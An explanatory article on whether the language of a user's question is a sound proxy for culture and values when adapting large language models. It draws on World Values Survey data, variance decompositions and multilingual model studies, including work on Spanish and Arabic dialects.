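# Language as a poor proxy for culture in aligning AI with users' values

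## Why the language of a question is taken as a sign of culture

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can converse in dozens of languages. Their users disagree about family, religion, work and politics, and many developers and researchers want a model's answers to suit people with different values. But usually the only information a model has about a user is the text of the question. A common shortcut is to treat the language of that text (the query language) as a sign of the user's culture, and the culture as a sign of the user's values.

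A woman in Madrid could ask an AI in Spanish whether her widowed mother should move in with the family or into a care home. So could a man in a village in Oaxaca, in southern Mexico, or a nurse in Los Angeles whose parents left that village forty years ago. The wording may not show which of them is asking. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) give a similar medical example in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, with a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca and a patient in Buenos Aires. All three write in Spanish, but they differ in their health beliefs, clinical norms and available resources. A proxy is something easy to observe that stands in for something hard to observe, and Bui and colleagues conclude that language is rarely a reliable proxy for culture.

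### The inference in four steps

Spelled out for the Spanish question, the shortcut runs like this:

1. The query language is Spanish.
2. The user therefore belongs to the population of Spanish speakers, or to whichever country the developer has in mind when thinking of Spanish.
3. That population has typical values, which surveys can measure. Suppose most of its members think that grown children should take in an ageing parent.
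4. The model should therefore give this user an answer that leans towards taking the mother in.

Every step after the first adds an assumption. Spanish is an official language in about twenty countries, so somebody has to decide which population to use. That population's typical view may be a poor guide to any one member if speakers of the language differ widely. Even if the woman in Madrid shares the majority view, she may not want advice based on it, since she may be asking because she has begun to doubt it.

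Conditioning means letting an answer depend on information about the user, and it can happen without anyone programming it. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that asking the same question in another language changes the cultural context that models use in their answers. A developer who has never thought about the four steps can therefore still release a product that behaves as if it followed them.

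### How researchers measure cultural alignment

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), a critique of current tests, defines a model's cultural alignment as how closely its behaviour reflects a culture's common beliefs about what is desirable and proper. Most experiments use the term more narrowly, to mean how closely a model's answers to value questions match a given human population's survey answers.

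The survey is usually the World Values Survey (WVS), which puts the same questions to national samples around the world. For example, respondents rate how important God is in their lives on a scale from 1 to 10 and say whether most people can be trusted. Researchers often merge the WVS with its European sister project, the European Values Study (EVS). The joint file for 2017–2022 covers 102 surveys and more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries or regions, according to the EVS's *new dataset versions* notice.

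Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, give perhaps the clearest method for turning this into a score. They keep the survey questions that have a clear "for" and "against", and for each one they calculate the share of a country's respondents who are in favour. To get the same figure for the model, they ask it to imagine surveying ten random people on the topic and to write down the replies, because asking it directly whether it supports something tends to produce too much agreement. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, labels each reply as pro, con or neither, and the proportion of pro to con replies gives the model's share in favour. The alignment score is the correlation between the country's shares and the model's shares over many topics.

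A correlation checks only whether the two columns rise and fall together. If 80%, 50% and 20% of a country's people favour three policies and the model's shares are 95%, 65% and 35%, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though each of the model's shares is 15 points too high. Countries also resemble one another. Most pairs of countries that Rystrøm and colleagues studied correlate at between 0.7 and 0.95, so answers copied from American respondents would look well aligned with most of the other countries. The best models in their tests reached only about 0.4. This is partly due to noise, since the models' stances shifted between repeated questions on the same topic far more than resampled human answers did.

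Other researchers measure a distance instead. Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, take a country's most common answer to each of 260 WVS questions, have the model pick one of the same numbered options, and compute

$$S = \left(1 - \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i - r_i)^2}}{d_{\max}}\right) \times 100$$

where $a_i$ is the country's answer to question $i$, $r_i$ is the model's, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance possible. This score does penalise a model that is off by the same amount everywhere. Its weakness is the most common answer itself: a country that splits 51 to 49 on a yes-or-no question gets the same entry as one that is unanimous.

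A third approach compares the model with individual people. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) matched 303 profiles of Egyptian respondents with 303 American ones of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. They described each person to the model and had it answer 30 survey questions as that person. Their "hard" score is the share of the model's answers that exactly match the respondent's. Their "soft" score gives partial credit on ordered scales. With $k$ options, an answer that misses by $m$ steps earns $1 - m/(k-1)$, so missing by one step on a four-point scale earns two thirds of a point.

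These methods measure different things, so a 60 from one is not directly comparable to a 0.4 from another. They also share an ageing benchmark. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) still relies on the seventh wave of the World Values Survey (WVS), whose interviews ran from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It acknowledges that the data's age is a limitation but notes that little else is as recent or as broad. The WVS began its eighth wave in January 2024 and planned to continue it into 2026. The European Values Study's *Survey 2026* outline dates the first new European fieldwork to December 2025.

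### An assumption that researchers state openly

Researchers equate language with culture when they choose which language to ask the model in and which country to compare it with, and several say so openly. None of the measures above requires them to do this.

AlKhamissi and colleagues assume that a language can serve as a proxy for its dominant culture. They acknowledge that French is a difficult case, because output from France gets more attention than output from Senegal, and suggest that prompts in a local dialect could help. They also assume that people in a culture mostly write in one dominant language, though they note that Egyptians may post their opinions online in English. To represent Egypt, their experiment used Arabic prompts in Modern Standard Arabic, a formal written standard that is shared across the Arab world and that Egyptians do not use in daily interactions.

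Rystrøm and colleagues also treat a prompt in Danish as coming from a Dane. For languages that several countries share, they deliberately leave the user's country ambiguous to see what the model assumes by default, without information about the user. This is a sensible way to study a model's default, but it doesn't justify building a product around that default.

Some researchers choose countries where language is most likely to work as a sign of culture. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) describes a preference for countries whose language has many native speakers and is relatively exclusive to that country. This reduces confounding, but the results may not carry over to languages shared by many countries, such as Spanish, Arabic or English.

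*Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviews 90 papers on culture in language models and finds that none of them explicitly defined culture. The papers used proxies instead, which the review sorts into demographic ones, such as language, region, religion or age, and semantic ones, such as food, kinship terms or values. Region appeared in 37 papers, language in 35 and both in 17. It is unclear whether the 17 are also part of the other two counts, so between 35 and 52 of the 90 papers used language as a proxy.

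In a newer and larger count, *CultureMINE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) found a higher share. Of the 378 papers they annotated, 72.8% used language as the main proxy for culture, 22.2% used a country or region, and 5% used something else. The two counts shouldn't be read as a trend, because only some of the *CultureMINE* papers concern values. Others cover topics such as slang, hate speech and translation, where language is the natural unit. Still, language is the field's usual label for culture, and Chakraborty and colleagues warn that such proxies can make a culture look fixed and uniform and can reinforce stereotypes.

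Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022) gave the same warning before ChatGPT was released, writing in *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* that language and culture are not interchangeable. They called it unjustified to assume that English carries a single set of worldviews and norms, and noted that one culture can also span several languages, as the fairly homogeneous culture of the Nordic countries does. Xu and colleagues accepted this point and sorted cultures by country, asking every question in English. They did so also because a model that is weak in Chinese may score badly in Chinese for lack of fluency, which reveals little about its knowledge of Chinese culture.

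### Why the shortcut persists

Researchers have known about the problem since at least 2022, but many still treat language as a sign of culture, mostly because every written question comes in some language. The user's health system, beliefs or country appear only if the user mentions them. Bui and colleagues say that language carries the cultural information "by necessity rather than by design". Rystrøm and colleagues give a similar reason for avoiding prompts that name a nationality: real users seldom mention theirs.

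Language also takes no extra work to observe, because the model has to read it anyway to reply. Conditioning on it feels harmless, since the developer does not need to look up the user's location, store a profile or ask about their religion.

The most substantial argument is that models learn from text, and people who write in Arabic generally describe different lives and hold different convictions than people who write in English. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the model stores these views along with the language, and that a prompt in Arabic activates the parts of the network that hold them. If so, asking in a language would bring answers somewhat closer to the views of its speakers without any help from the developer. Whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

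Even if the mechanism works as described, it favours the people who wrote the text. Somebody in a village in Oaxaca has probably contributed far less Spanish to the internet than a newspaper in Madrid. Consistent with this, AlKhamissi and colleagues found that alignment, averaged over their models, languages and countries, was better for respondents of higher social class and with more education.

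### Three parts of an answer, and four signals

Professionals disagree about whether the answer to a question should change with the language. Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether answers to medical questions should be the same in every language or adapted to the cultural framework of the language used. Averaged over the three countries, about 61% of language-technology researchers and 54% of medical professionals preferred the same answer in every language, compared with 19% of anthropologists. But respondents had to pick one option for the whole answer, and Bui and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from the survey whether people were thinking of the medical content, the style of communication or both.

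It helps to take an answer apart. The reply to the question about the widowed mother would contain at least three kinds of material.

Some facts hold everywhere, such as how a drug acts in the body. Other facts and rules depend on the place, such as what a care home costs and which public benefits help to pay for it. Bui and colleagues describe how American guidelines for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, use a tool with about ten variables to estimate the risk of a fracture, while guidelines in German-speaking countries use one with more than fifty. A German speaker under treatment in Boston will presumably be assessed with the American tool, whatever language she types in.

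The language of a query is real evidence of how direct and formal the reply should be, because conventions of politeness are partly built into a language. Hershcovich and colleagues give the example that Polish speakers can phrase an offer of help as a command, which would sound rude in English. But knowing only that the language is Spanish doesn't settle which variety to use, since the grammar used in Spain differs considerably from that used in Argentina.

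Cultural alignment scores try to capture value judgments, such as whether a daughter owes her mother a room. Wrong guesses are hardest to catch here, because the user can check a benefit rule with the local authority but has no such way to check advice subtly slanted towards what most people in some country think.

Language is one of four signals a model could use to adapt its answers to a user. The query language is always available, but its speakers may be scattered over many countries. A stated country is one that users name as their own or say they live in. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tests it separately from language by adding a sentence such as "I am from India" to the prompt. The jurisdiction is the country or region whose laws and public rules apply to the user's situation, which may not be where the user comes from. An explicit preference is what users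 say they want taken into account, in the conversation or in saved settings.

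## How far people who share a language differ in their values

The third step of the shortcut is the claim that speakers of a language have typical values. Researchers can check this against surveys of people, without using a language model. If this were true, answers from Madrid, Mexico City and Lima would be similar to one another and clearly different from answers from Amman or Lagos.

### The same question in three languages

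The World Values Survey asks people to rate how justifiable homosexuality is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Few questions divide countries so sharply, so if language goes along with values anywhere, it should do so here. *Justifiability of homosexuality*, a page on the LGBT rights website Equaldex, counts ratings of 1 to 3 as "not justifiable" and gives the share of people in each country who gave those ratings in interviews held between 2017 and 2022. The survey's files for Argentina, Guatemala and the United States allow the same calculation for three more countries.

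| Language | Share of people who rate homosexuality 1, 2 or 3 out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Spanish | Spain 16%, Argentina 19%, Uruguay 24%, Chile 29%, Mexico 43%, Ecuador 53%, Guatemala 54%, Bolivia 55%, Peru 65% |
| Arabic | Iraq 56%, Morocco 68%, Lebanon 79%, Libya 92%, Tunisia 94%, Jordan 95% |
| English | Canada 10%, United States 23%, Kenya 65%, Nigeria 94% |

The Spanish-speaking countries average about 40% and the Arabic-speaking ones about 81%, but countries that share a language also differ widely. The range is 49 points among the Spanish-speaking countries, 40 among the Arabic-speaking ones and 85 among the English-speaking ones. Peru, for example, is almost 50 points from Spain but only three from Morocco.

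Arabic is a better guide to how many people are at the accepting end of the scale. In these six countries, between 0.6% (Jordan) and 6% (Morocco) of people gave a rating of 8 or more, so a model could correctly infer from a user's Arabic that full acceptance is rare around them. But it would be wrong to assume near-universal rejection in all six, since about 42% of Iraqis chose a middle rating or gave no answer.

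The English row includes Kenya and Nigeria, where English is an official language but most people grew up speaking something else. The World Values Survey requires a translation into every language that at least 15% of a country's people speak, so the Nigerian 94% includes many people who would never write to a chatbot in English. Those who would are probably more urban and educated, and perhaps more liberal. But even if their figure were 20 points lower, it would be far closer to Jordan's than to Canada's.

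The same countries compare differently on divorce. Pew Research Center's *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of adults in 25 countries, none of them mainly Arabic-speaking, on whether various behaviours are morally wrong. Divorce was wrong according to 22% of Americans and 30% of Kenyans (Deseret News, 2026), and 55% of Nigerians (Christian Today, *In many countries, people see others as morally good*). By comparison, 39% of Americans called homosexuality wrong (Religion News Service), as did 80% of Kenyans and 96% of Nigerians (MambaOnline, *Almost Half of South Africans Believe Homosexuality Is Morally Wrong*). So Kenyans are close to Americans on divorce but much closer to Nigerians on homosexuality. A model that has correctly learned that Kenya is "conservative" on one question can't infer that it is conservative on another.

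Values also change while the language stays the same. The share of Kenyans against divorce halved in twelve years, from 59% in 2013. In Britain, 12% of people thought homosexuality justifiable in 1981, 33% in 2009 and 66% in 2022, according to The Conversation's *The UK now ranks as one of the most socially liberal countries*. Values don't necessarily change in the same way across countries that share a language. An analysis of six Latin American countries on the LSE (2022) blog found that tolerance of homosexuality had risen steadily since around 1990, except in Peru and Colombia.

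### Splitting up the variance

Comparing the two most extreme countries exaggerates the disagreement within a language, because adding more countries to the list can only widen the range. It also leaves out the disagreement inside each country. A fairer method uses the variance, which is the average squared distance of people's answers from the overall mean, and splits it into three parts:

total variance = variance between languages + variance between countries within a language + variance within countries

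In symbols,

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{Var}(\mu_L)+\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(\mu_C\mid L)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid C)\right]$$

where $Y$ is one person's answer, $L$ is the person's language, $C$ is the country, $\mu_L$ and $\mu_C$ are the average answers for that language and that country, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the groups. The formula pretends that each country has only one language.

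The query language alone could explain only the variance in values between languages. Adding the user's country, for example that a Spanish speaker is Peruvian, could also explain the variance between countries that share a language. Neither piece of information could explain the variance within a country, such as disagreement among Peruvians.

A rough calculation from Equaldex's figures splits the variance in attitudes to homosexuality into differences within countries, between countries that share a language, and between languages. It uses three countries for each language, all weighted equally: Spain, Mexico and Peru for Spanish; Morocco, Lebanon and Jordan for Arabic; and Canada, Kenya and Nigeria for English. People score 1 if they rate homosexuality 1 to 3, and 0 otherwise. The variance of such a score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of ones. Across all nine countries $p$ is 0.595,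 so the total variance is 0.241. The variance is $0.162 \times 0.838 = 0.136$ within Spain and 0.245 within Mexico, and it averages 0.156 over the nine countries. The average scores are 0.41 for Spanish, 0.81 for Arabic and 0.56 for English, which gives a variance of 0.027 between languages. Subtracting 0.156 and 0.027 from the total leaves 0.058 for differences between countries that share a language.

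As shares of the total, that is 11% between languages, 24% between countries within a language and 65% within countries.

Suppose a model guesses whether each user is in the "not justifiable" group by going with the majority of whatever population it can identify, and we count its correct guesses.

| What the model knows | Variance explained | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 59% |
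| The language | 11% | 65% |
| The language and the country | 35% | 78% |

Knowing a user's language raises the accuracy of a guess about whether they reject homosexuality from 59% to 65%. For Spanish speakers, the best guess is that they do not reject it, which is right for 84% of Spaniards, 57% of Mexicans and 35% of Peruvians.

These numbers depend on the choice of countries. Swapping Nigeria for the United States raises the share between languages to 18% and lowers the share between countries within a language to 14%. Weighting countries by their number of speakers would change the numbers again, so the calculation can't settle whether language or country matters more in general. The swap barely changes the share within countries, which goes from 65% to 68%. Countries differ unusually strongly on this question, so for most values, disagreement within countries probably makes up more of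 the total.

### Is country a better stand-in for culture?

In the calculation above, country explained more of the variance than language did, but still left most of it unexplained. *Does Country Equate with Culture* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) examined the same problem on a far larger scale, pooling 558 studies that used the framework of Geert Hofstede, the Dutch psychologist who popularized national culture scores. The framework has four dimensions: power distance (how readily people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity (valuing competition and success over care and solidarity) and uncertainty avoidance (how nervous unpredictable situations make people).

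Differences between countries accounted for 16% to 21% of the variance in work-related values, depending on the dimension, and the rest lay within countries. Occupation often explained more than country did. Sorting people into seven occupational groups accounted for about half of the variance in power distance. Taras and colleagues then used a statistical procedure to group people with similar values, and found between four and eight clusters worldwide. The four clusters for individualism followed personal and national wealth more than geography. They suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work-related values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away.

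The exact percentages deserve some caution. Each data point was a sample average, which hid disagreement within the sample and would make countries look more uniform than they are. Taras and colleagues also merged some countries with little data into regions, which would have the opposite effect. All the Arab countries formed one region, so any difference between Jordan and Morocco counted as variation *within* a "country". The average respondent was 29 and had 14 years of education, so the samples don't represent humanity as a whole. The data also cover work values, which aren't the same as views on matters such as divorce.

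Other estimates give country an even smaller role. Taras and colleagues note that Hofstede himself attributed 4.2% of the variance in individual survey responses to country. *A New Way to Look at the Data*, an article on similarities between groups, cites findings that people's values and personality traits vary 9 to 15 times as much within countries as between them, which would mean country accounts for 6% to 10% of the variance.

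Defenders of national averages mostly accept these numbers but dispute their relevance. According to Taras and colleagues, Hofstede answered his critics by saying that his scores describe nations and are unsuitable for individuals. Michael Minkov, who had analysed values by region with Hofstede in 2012, later joined Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues in a fuller defence, *On "Nationology"* (2021). They argue that culture is collective by definition, so pointing to individual differences misunderstands the word. They compare a nation to a gravitational field that pulls its members towards a centre. Using WVS data, they show that once individual answers are averaged over towns or regions, differences between nations account for most of the remaining variation.

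Both sides can be right, and some made-up numbers show why. Say that 20% of the variance among individuals lies between countries and 80% within them. Now replace individuals with the averages of random groups of 100 compatriots. Averaging divides the within-country part by 100, from 80 to 0.8, and leaves the between-country part at 20. Country now accounts for $20/20.8$, or 96%, of the variance. Nobody's values have changed. (Real towns are not random groups, so the effect would be weaker in practice.)

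The 96% may be the more useful figure for a broadcaster or a health ministry, which addresses a whole population. But a chatbot answers one person at a time. The values of the daughter asking about her widowed mother may differ from the average of a hundred Spaniards, so the 20 and 80 split is the relevant one for her.

Neither side gives much support to using language as a proxy for values. Akaliyski and colleagues report that linguistic groups explain a negligible amount of the variation in values beyond what nations already explain. This shows only that language adds little when the user's country is available to the model. Usually it isn't, so it also matters how well language can substitute for it.

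The best evidence for language as a proxy for culture comes from Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*. They used the family tree of the world's languages to measure how closely related two nations' languages are, and estimated how much of the difference between national averages this relatedness could account for. The figure was roughly half for traditional versus secular values and about 80% for survival versus self-expression values, the two main dimensions of the World Values Survey. Nations with related languages tend to have similar average values because they often share ancestors, colonisers or institutions.

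That is a substantial finding about averages, but the percentages are much smaller for individuals. If nations account for a fifth of the variance among individuals, then 80% of that fifth is 16%, and half of it is 10%. This is only a rough guide, since Taras and colleagues measured different values. Claessens and colleagues also took into account all the languages spoken in a nation, weighted by their number of speakers. In Nigeria that means Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and many more. A question typed in English contains none of this information, and its language alone would group a Nigerian user with Canadians.

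### One country, several languages

Taras and colleagues cite Nigeria as a country that the British assembled in 1914 from two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience. They point out that cultures can be nearly identical on both sides of such borders and differ within them. A user in Kano might write in Hausa and one in Lagos in Yoruba or English, and one would naturally expect their values to differ.

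On some questions, language groups within a country can differ only a little. If 96% of Nigerians call homosexuality wrong, at most 4% do not. Even if that 4% all belonged to one language group that made up a fifth of the population, at least 80% of the group would still call it wrong. A model can therefore learn very little about a Nigerian's view on this question from whether they use English or Hausa, whereas English speakers in Nigeria and Canada come from populations with almost opposite views.

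MambaOnline gives Pew's figure for India as 59%. With a national figure of that size, Hindi, Tamil and Bengali speakers could differ widely from each other, but the figure alone can't show whether they do.

Switzerland shares its three largest languages with bigger neighbours. A model that inferred culture from language would treat Zurich as culturally German, Geneva as French and Lugano as Italian. Some cross-cultural researchers have instead scored Switzerland's German-, French- and Italian-speaking regions separately. Taras and colleagues consider this an improvement, but complain that the regional scores seldom come with any measure of the variation inside each region. Without that measure, the scores still treat each region as uniform.

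### Reading the dialect

An obvious fix is to look at which variety of Spanish or Arabic the user writes. Capdevila, Villa Turek and colleagues (2025) argue for doing this with Spanish in *Crossing Borders Without Crossing Boundaries*. Someone who writes *vos tenés* for "you have" comes from a different set of countries than someone who writes *tú tienes*. Corn is *maíz* in Spain, *choclo* in much of South America and often *elote* in Mexico. Capdevila and colleagues recommend that models infer a user's locale from such clues together with metadata such as location, and that developers support at least five variants of Spanish. They want users to feel at home and keep coming back, and dialect is a sensible guide for that purpose.

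Regional vocabulary is much less useful for inferring values. *Vos* is common in both Argentina, where 19% of people reject homosexuality, and Guatemala, where 54% do. *Choclo* could come from an Argentine or a Peruvian, and in Peru the share is 65%. Several such words together could narrow down the country further, but a two-line question about a care home may not contain any of them. Capdevila and colleagues also acknowledge that word-use data do not sort the Spanish-speaking countries into neat groups.

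The difficulty is greater in Arabic. Capdevila and colleagues observe that written Arabic is similar or even identical across regions, while the spoken forms can differ so much that speakers may not understand each other. An Iraqi and a Jordanian who ask a chatbot a question in Modern Standard Arabic, the shared written standard, could write almost the same sentence, although their countries are 40 points apart in the WVS figures. Casual messages, typed the way people talk, reveal much more about where the writer is from than formal ones do.

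Even perfect dialect detection would, at best, identify a user's country. In the nine-country example, knowing the country makes the guess right 78% of the time rather than 65%, a worthwhile gain, but the guess is still wrong for more than one user in five. Dialect could also suggest the wrong country, because it shows where people learned to speak rather than where they live now.

Some varieties of a language are social rather than regional, and might reveal a user's education or occupation. Taras and colleagues' findings suggest that these could predict some values better than nationality does. But it would be hard to defend a product that adjusted its moral advice because the user sounded working-class.

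### How well models know the varieties of Spanish

The fix also requires models that know the varieties of the language. Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Es igual pero no es lo mismo* ("It's the same but not the same"), gave nine models 30 multiple-choice questions, 20 on grammar and 10 on vocabulary. They told each model to answer as a native of one of seven dialect areas and to pick whatever sounded most natural. One question tests the verb for "to stand up", which is *levantarse* in Spain and *pararse* in Mexico.

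The models did best on the Spanish of Spain. Answering as a Spaniard, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 29 of 30 questions right, and the weakest model got 17. As a speaker of Rioplatense Spanish, the variety of Argentina and Uruguay, GPT-4o scored 28, but three other models scored 10. No model scored more than 21 for Mexico and Central America, the area with the most speakers. The average score for each variety had a correlation of 0.94 with the amount of text from those countries in a large web corpus. This is only suggestive, because it rests on seven varieties and 30 questions, but it fits the explanation that models do best on the Spanish they were trained on most.

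Kawasaki (2026), in *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries*, ran a much bigger test, on vocabulary alone. It used a database in which local linguists marked which words are predominant in each country for 934 concepts. Ten models answered two types of question, one of which asked whether people in a given country typically use a given word. GPT-4o was the most accurate on these yes-or-no questions, at 70%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

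In the multiple-choice version, the model picked every word on a list that people in the country would use. Kawasaki scored the overlap $J$ between the model's words and the linguists' words (the number in both sets divided by the number in either), and corrected it for luck:

$$J_{\text{adj}} = \frac{J - \mathbb{E}[J]}{1 - \mathbb{E}[J]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[J]$ is roughly the overlap that random picking would produce. For "car", the database lists six words, of which Argentines mainly use *auto*, *automóvil* and *coche*. A model that picked *auto* and *carro* would have one word right out of four in either set, so $J$ is 0.25. Two random picks would do equally well on average, so the corrected score is 0. A perfect answer scores 1. The best average, again GPT-4o's, was 0.35, against 0.14 for a crude baseline that simply ticked the first few options.

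Spain ranked first for eight of the ten models in the yes-or-no version and for nine in the multiple-choice version. Chile ranked last for every model in the multiple-choice version. Other rankings varied more between versions. Equatorial Guinea, for example, averaged last in one and third in the other. Some low scores reflect a tendency to answer "no" more than a lack of knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted only 1.5% of the words that people actually use, yet it beat the baseline on multiple choice.

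GPT-4o dates from 2024 and most of the other models in both tests are small, so the strongest current models may well do better. A bigger problem for the repair is that Mayor-Rocher and colleagues and Kawasaki told the models where the speaker was from and asked about the words. To adapt to a user, a model has to do the reverse and infer the place from the words, and neither study measured how often it would succeed with an ordinary question.

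## Whether changing the language brings a model closer to its speakers

Researchers can test the shortcut by asking a model the same question in several languages and changing nothing else. Two possible results are easy to confuse. The answer may change with the language, and it may change in the direction of what the speakers of that language think. Take the survey question on homosexuality, with its scale from 1 to 10, and suppose that the speakers of some language average 3 while a model asked in English answers 8. If the model answers 7 in their language, the switch has brought it one point closer to them, though it is still four points off. If it answers 9, the switch has moved it just as far in the wrong direction. The gain from using the language is

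$$G = |m_{\text{en}} - s| - |m_{\ell} - s|$$

where $m_{\text{en}}$ is the model's answer in English, $m_{\ell}$ its answer in the other language and $s$ the speakers' average. In the example $G$ is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

The shortcut only makes sense if $G$ is clearly positive, but few studies measure it. Most either compare a model's answers with each other or compare its answers in a language with those of the language's speakers without checking whether its answers in English would have been just as close.

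### Which places the answers are about

Language has its clearest effect on the content of open-ended answers. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, basing them on real chatbot conversations and leaving out anything that could hint at a culture. Five small and mid-sized open models answered in English, Chinese, Hindi, Hebrew, Swahili and Brazilian Portuguese. Jain and Chopra then translated all the answers into English and had another model label each one as Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American or Jewish. Most answers got the label matching the language of the question.

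The judge had to pick one of the six labels, so it could label an answer Indian whether the answer mentioned rupees once or was built around the duties of an Indian joint family. The test shows that some cultural context came with the language, but not how much of the advice depended on it.

The answers also differed in quality, with those in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew scoring consistently lower than those in the other three languages. To check whether the judge was biased against Hindi, Jain and Chopra translated some answers in both directions. Answers written in English and translated into Hindi beat answers written in Hindi and translated into English. This complicates comparisons of values across languages, since an answer in Hindi can differ from the English one because it reflects Indian values more closely or because its quality is lower.

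Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, ran a much larger test of content. They asked eight models 1,320 open questions, such as what values shape family life, in 24 languages. They told the models to choose a place themselves and answer briefly about it. Depending on the model, 43% to 78% of the answers were about a country where the question's language is official.

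The rate also varied by language, from 31% for English to 83% for Assamese, a language of north-eastern India. It was 66% for Spanish and 69% for Arabic. But these rates include answers about any country with the right official language, so an answer about Spain counts even if the user is in Lima. The share of Spanish answers about the user's own country is therefore at most 66%, and presumably much lower.

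Language was a weaker guide to which country an answer would refer to when the language had a lot of text online. Russian (36%) and Chinese (48%) were also low, and languages with more web text tended to have answers covering more countries (rank correlation 0.84). When the models chose a country outside the language's home countries, it was mostly Japan or the United States. In English they referred to Japan 2,893 times in 10,560 answers, almost as often as to all the countries where English is official combined. Someone who asks in English what role neighbours play is probably not asking about Japan. However, the prompt forced the models to pick a place, which an ordinary question doesn't.

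Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also compared open models before and after the later stages of training, in English only. Models trained only on raw text spread their answers more evenly over countries. The concentration on Japan and the United States appeared once developers had trained them on example answers. This weakens the argument that prompting a model in a language simply brings out what its speakers have written, because later training changes the model's answers.

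A model can also mention a country without reflecting its values. It could answer the question about the widowed mother in Hindi, describe an Indian household in convincing detail, and still advise the daughter to put her own career first.

### Comparing the answers with surveys

The best evidence that language helps comes from tests that also gave the model other clues. AlKhamissi and colleagues, who had models answer as particular Egyptian and American respondents, found a closer match when the prompts were in the culture's dominant language. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), which comes close to measuring $G$ directly, reports that prompts in the local language, which also named the society, produced a modest gain over English prompts, raising the correlation between models' and people's ratings by 0.04 to 0.12.

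Rystrøm and colleagues left out such clues and gave the models only the language, which was Danish, Dutch, Portuguese or English. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma and three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. They wanted to know whether a model that handles a language better also agrees more with the people who speak it. For each model and language they collected 300 replies, of which between 111 and 299 were usable, and fitted a regression. In simplified form it is

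$$\text{alignment}_i = \alpha_{\text{model}} + \beta_1 \, \text{consistency}_i + \beta_{f,\ell} \, \text{capability}_i + \text{error}_i$$

Alignment is the correlation between the model's stances and those in the survey. Capability is the model's average score on benchmarks in that language. Consistency is how closely a model's stances agree when it is given the same topics again. Each model has its own intercept, $\alpha_{\text{model}}$. The slope $\beta_{f,\ell}$ can differ for each model family $f$ and language $\ell$, so capability could improve alignment in Danish, for example, but have no effect in Dutch.

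For Gemma, the slope of survey agreement against language ability was positive in all four languages. For the OpenAI models, it was 0.11 in English, 0.089 in Portuguese, 0.009 in Danish and −0.19 in Dutch, and only the English and Dutch slopes differ from zero by more than chance would explain. The better an OpenAI model was at Dutch, the worse its Dutch answers matched the survey. Each slope is based on only three models, so one unusual model could change it. These results give no sign that greater fluency generally improves agreement with the survey.

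Consistency had a much larger coefficient, 0.62, so a model whose consistency is 0.1 higher tends to score about 0.06 higher on alignment. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, since random variation in answers pulls any correlation towards zero. Agreement between resampled human answers ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, and the models' answers agreed much less, particularly outside English.

A second regression tested whether the models' answers were closer to American values or to those of the places where the language is native. Five of the six models were closer to American values when answering in Dutch, and three of the six were in Danish. These ought to be easy cases, because each language belongs mainly to one country and so indicates which population a question comes from.

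In Portuguese, none of the six models leaned towards American values. Rystrøm and colleagues chose the language partly to see whether models would side with Portugal or Brazil, whose values differ clearly, but their test of American bias can't show this because it pools the two countries' values as "local". Brazil has about twenty times as many people as Portugal, so if the pooling follows population, a model that always answered like a Brazilian would score very well and be of little use to someone in Porto. Rystrøm and colleagues end by suggesting that future methods shouldn't rely on language alone.

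### One set of answers for twelve countries

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, covered far more countries with one small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from 2024. They used 13 survey items that ask how justifiable something is, from cheating on taxes to divorce, and put each item to the model ten times in every language that the surveys had used. Averaging the ten replies gives a list of 13 numbers for each language. Each country then gets a weighted mix of these lists,

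$$v_c = \sum_{\ell} w_{c,\ell} \, v_{\ell}$$

where $v_{\ell}$ is the list for language $\ell$ and $w_{c,\ell}$ is the share of the country's survey interviews held in that language. Switzerland, for example, gets about 70% of the German list, 25% of the French one and 5% of the Italian one.

A country with only one survey language has a weight of 1 on that language, so it gets that language's list unchanged. Seven countries and territories, including Iraq and Jordan, held all their interviews in Arabic, and twelve, including Argentina, Mexico and Peru, held all of theirs in Spanish. The twelve therefore have identical model answers, whatever their people think. The model's rating of homosexuality can't be right for both Argentina and Peru, because it is the same number for each, and more than three times as many people firmly reject homosexuality in Peru as in Argentina.

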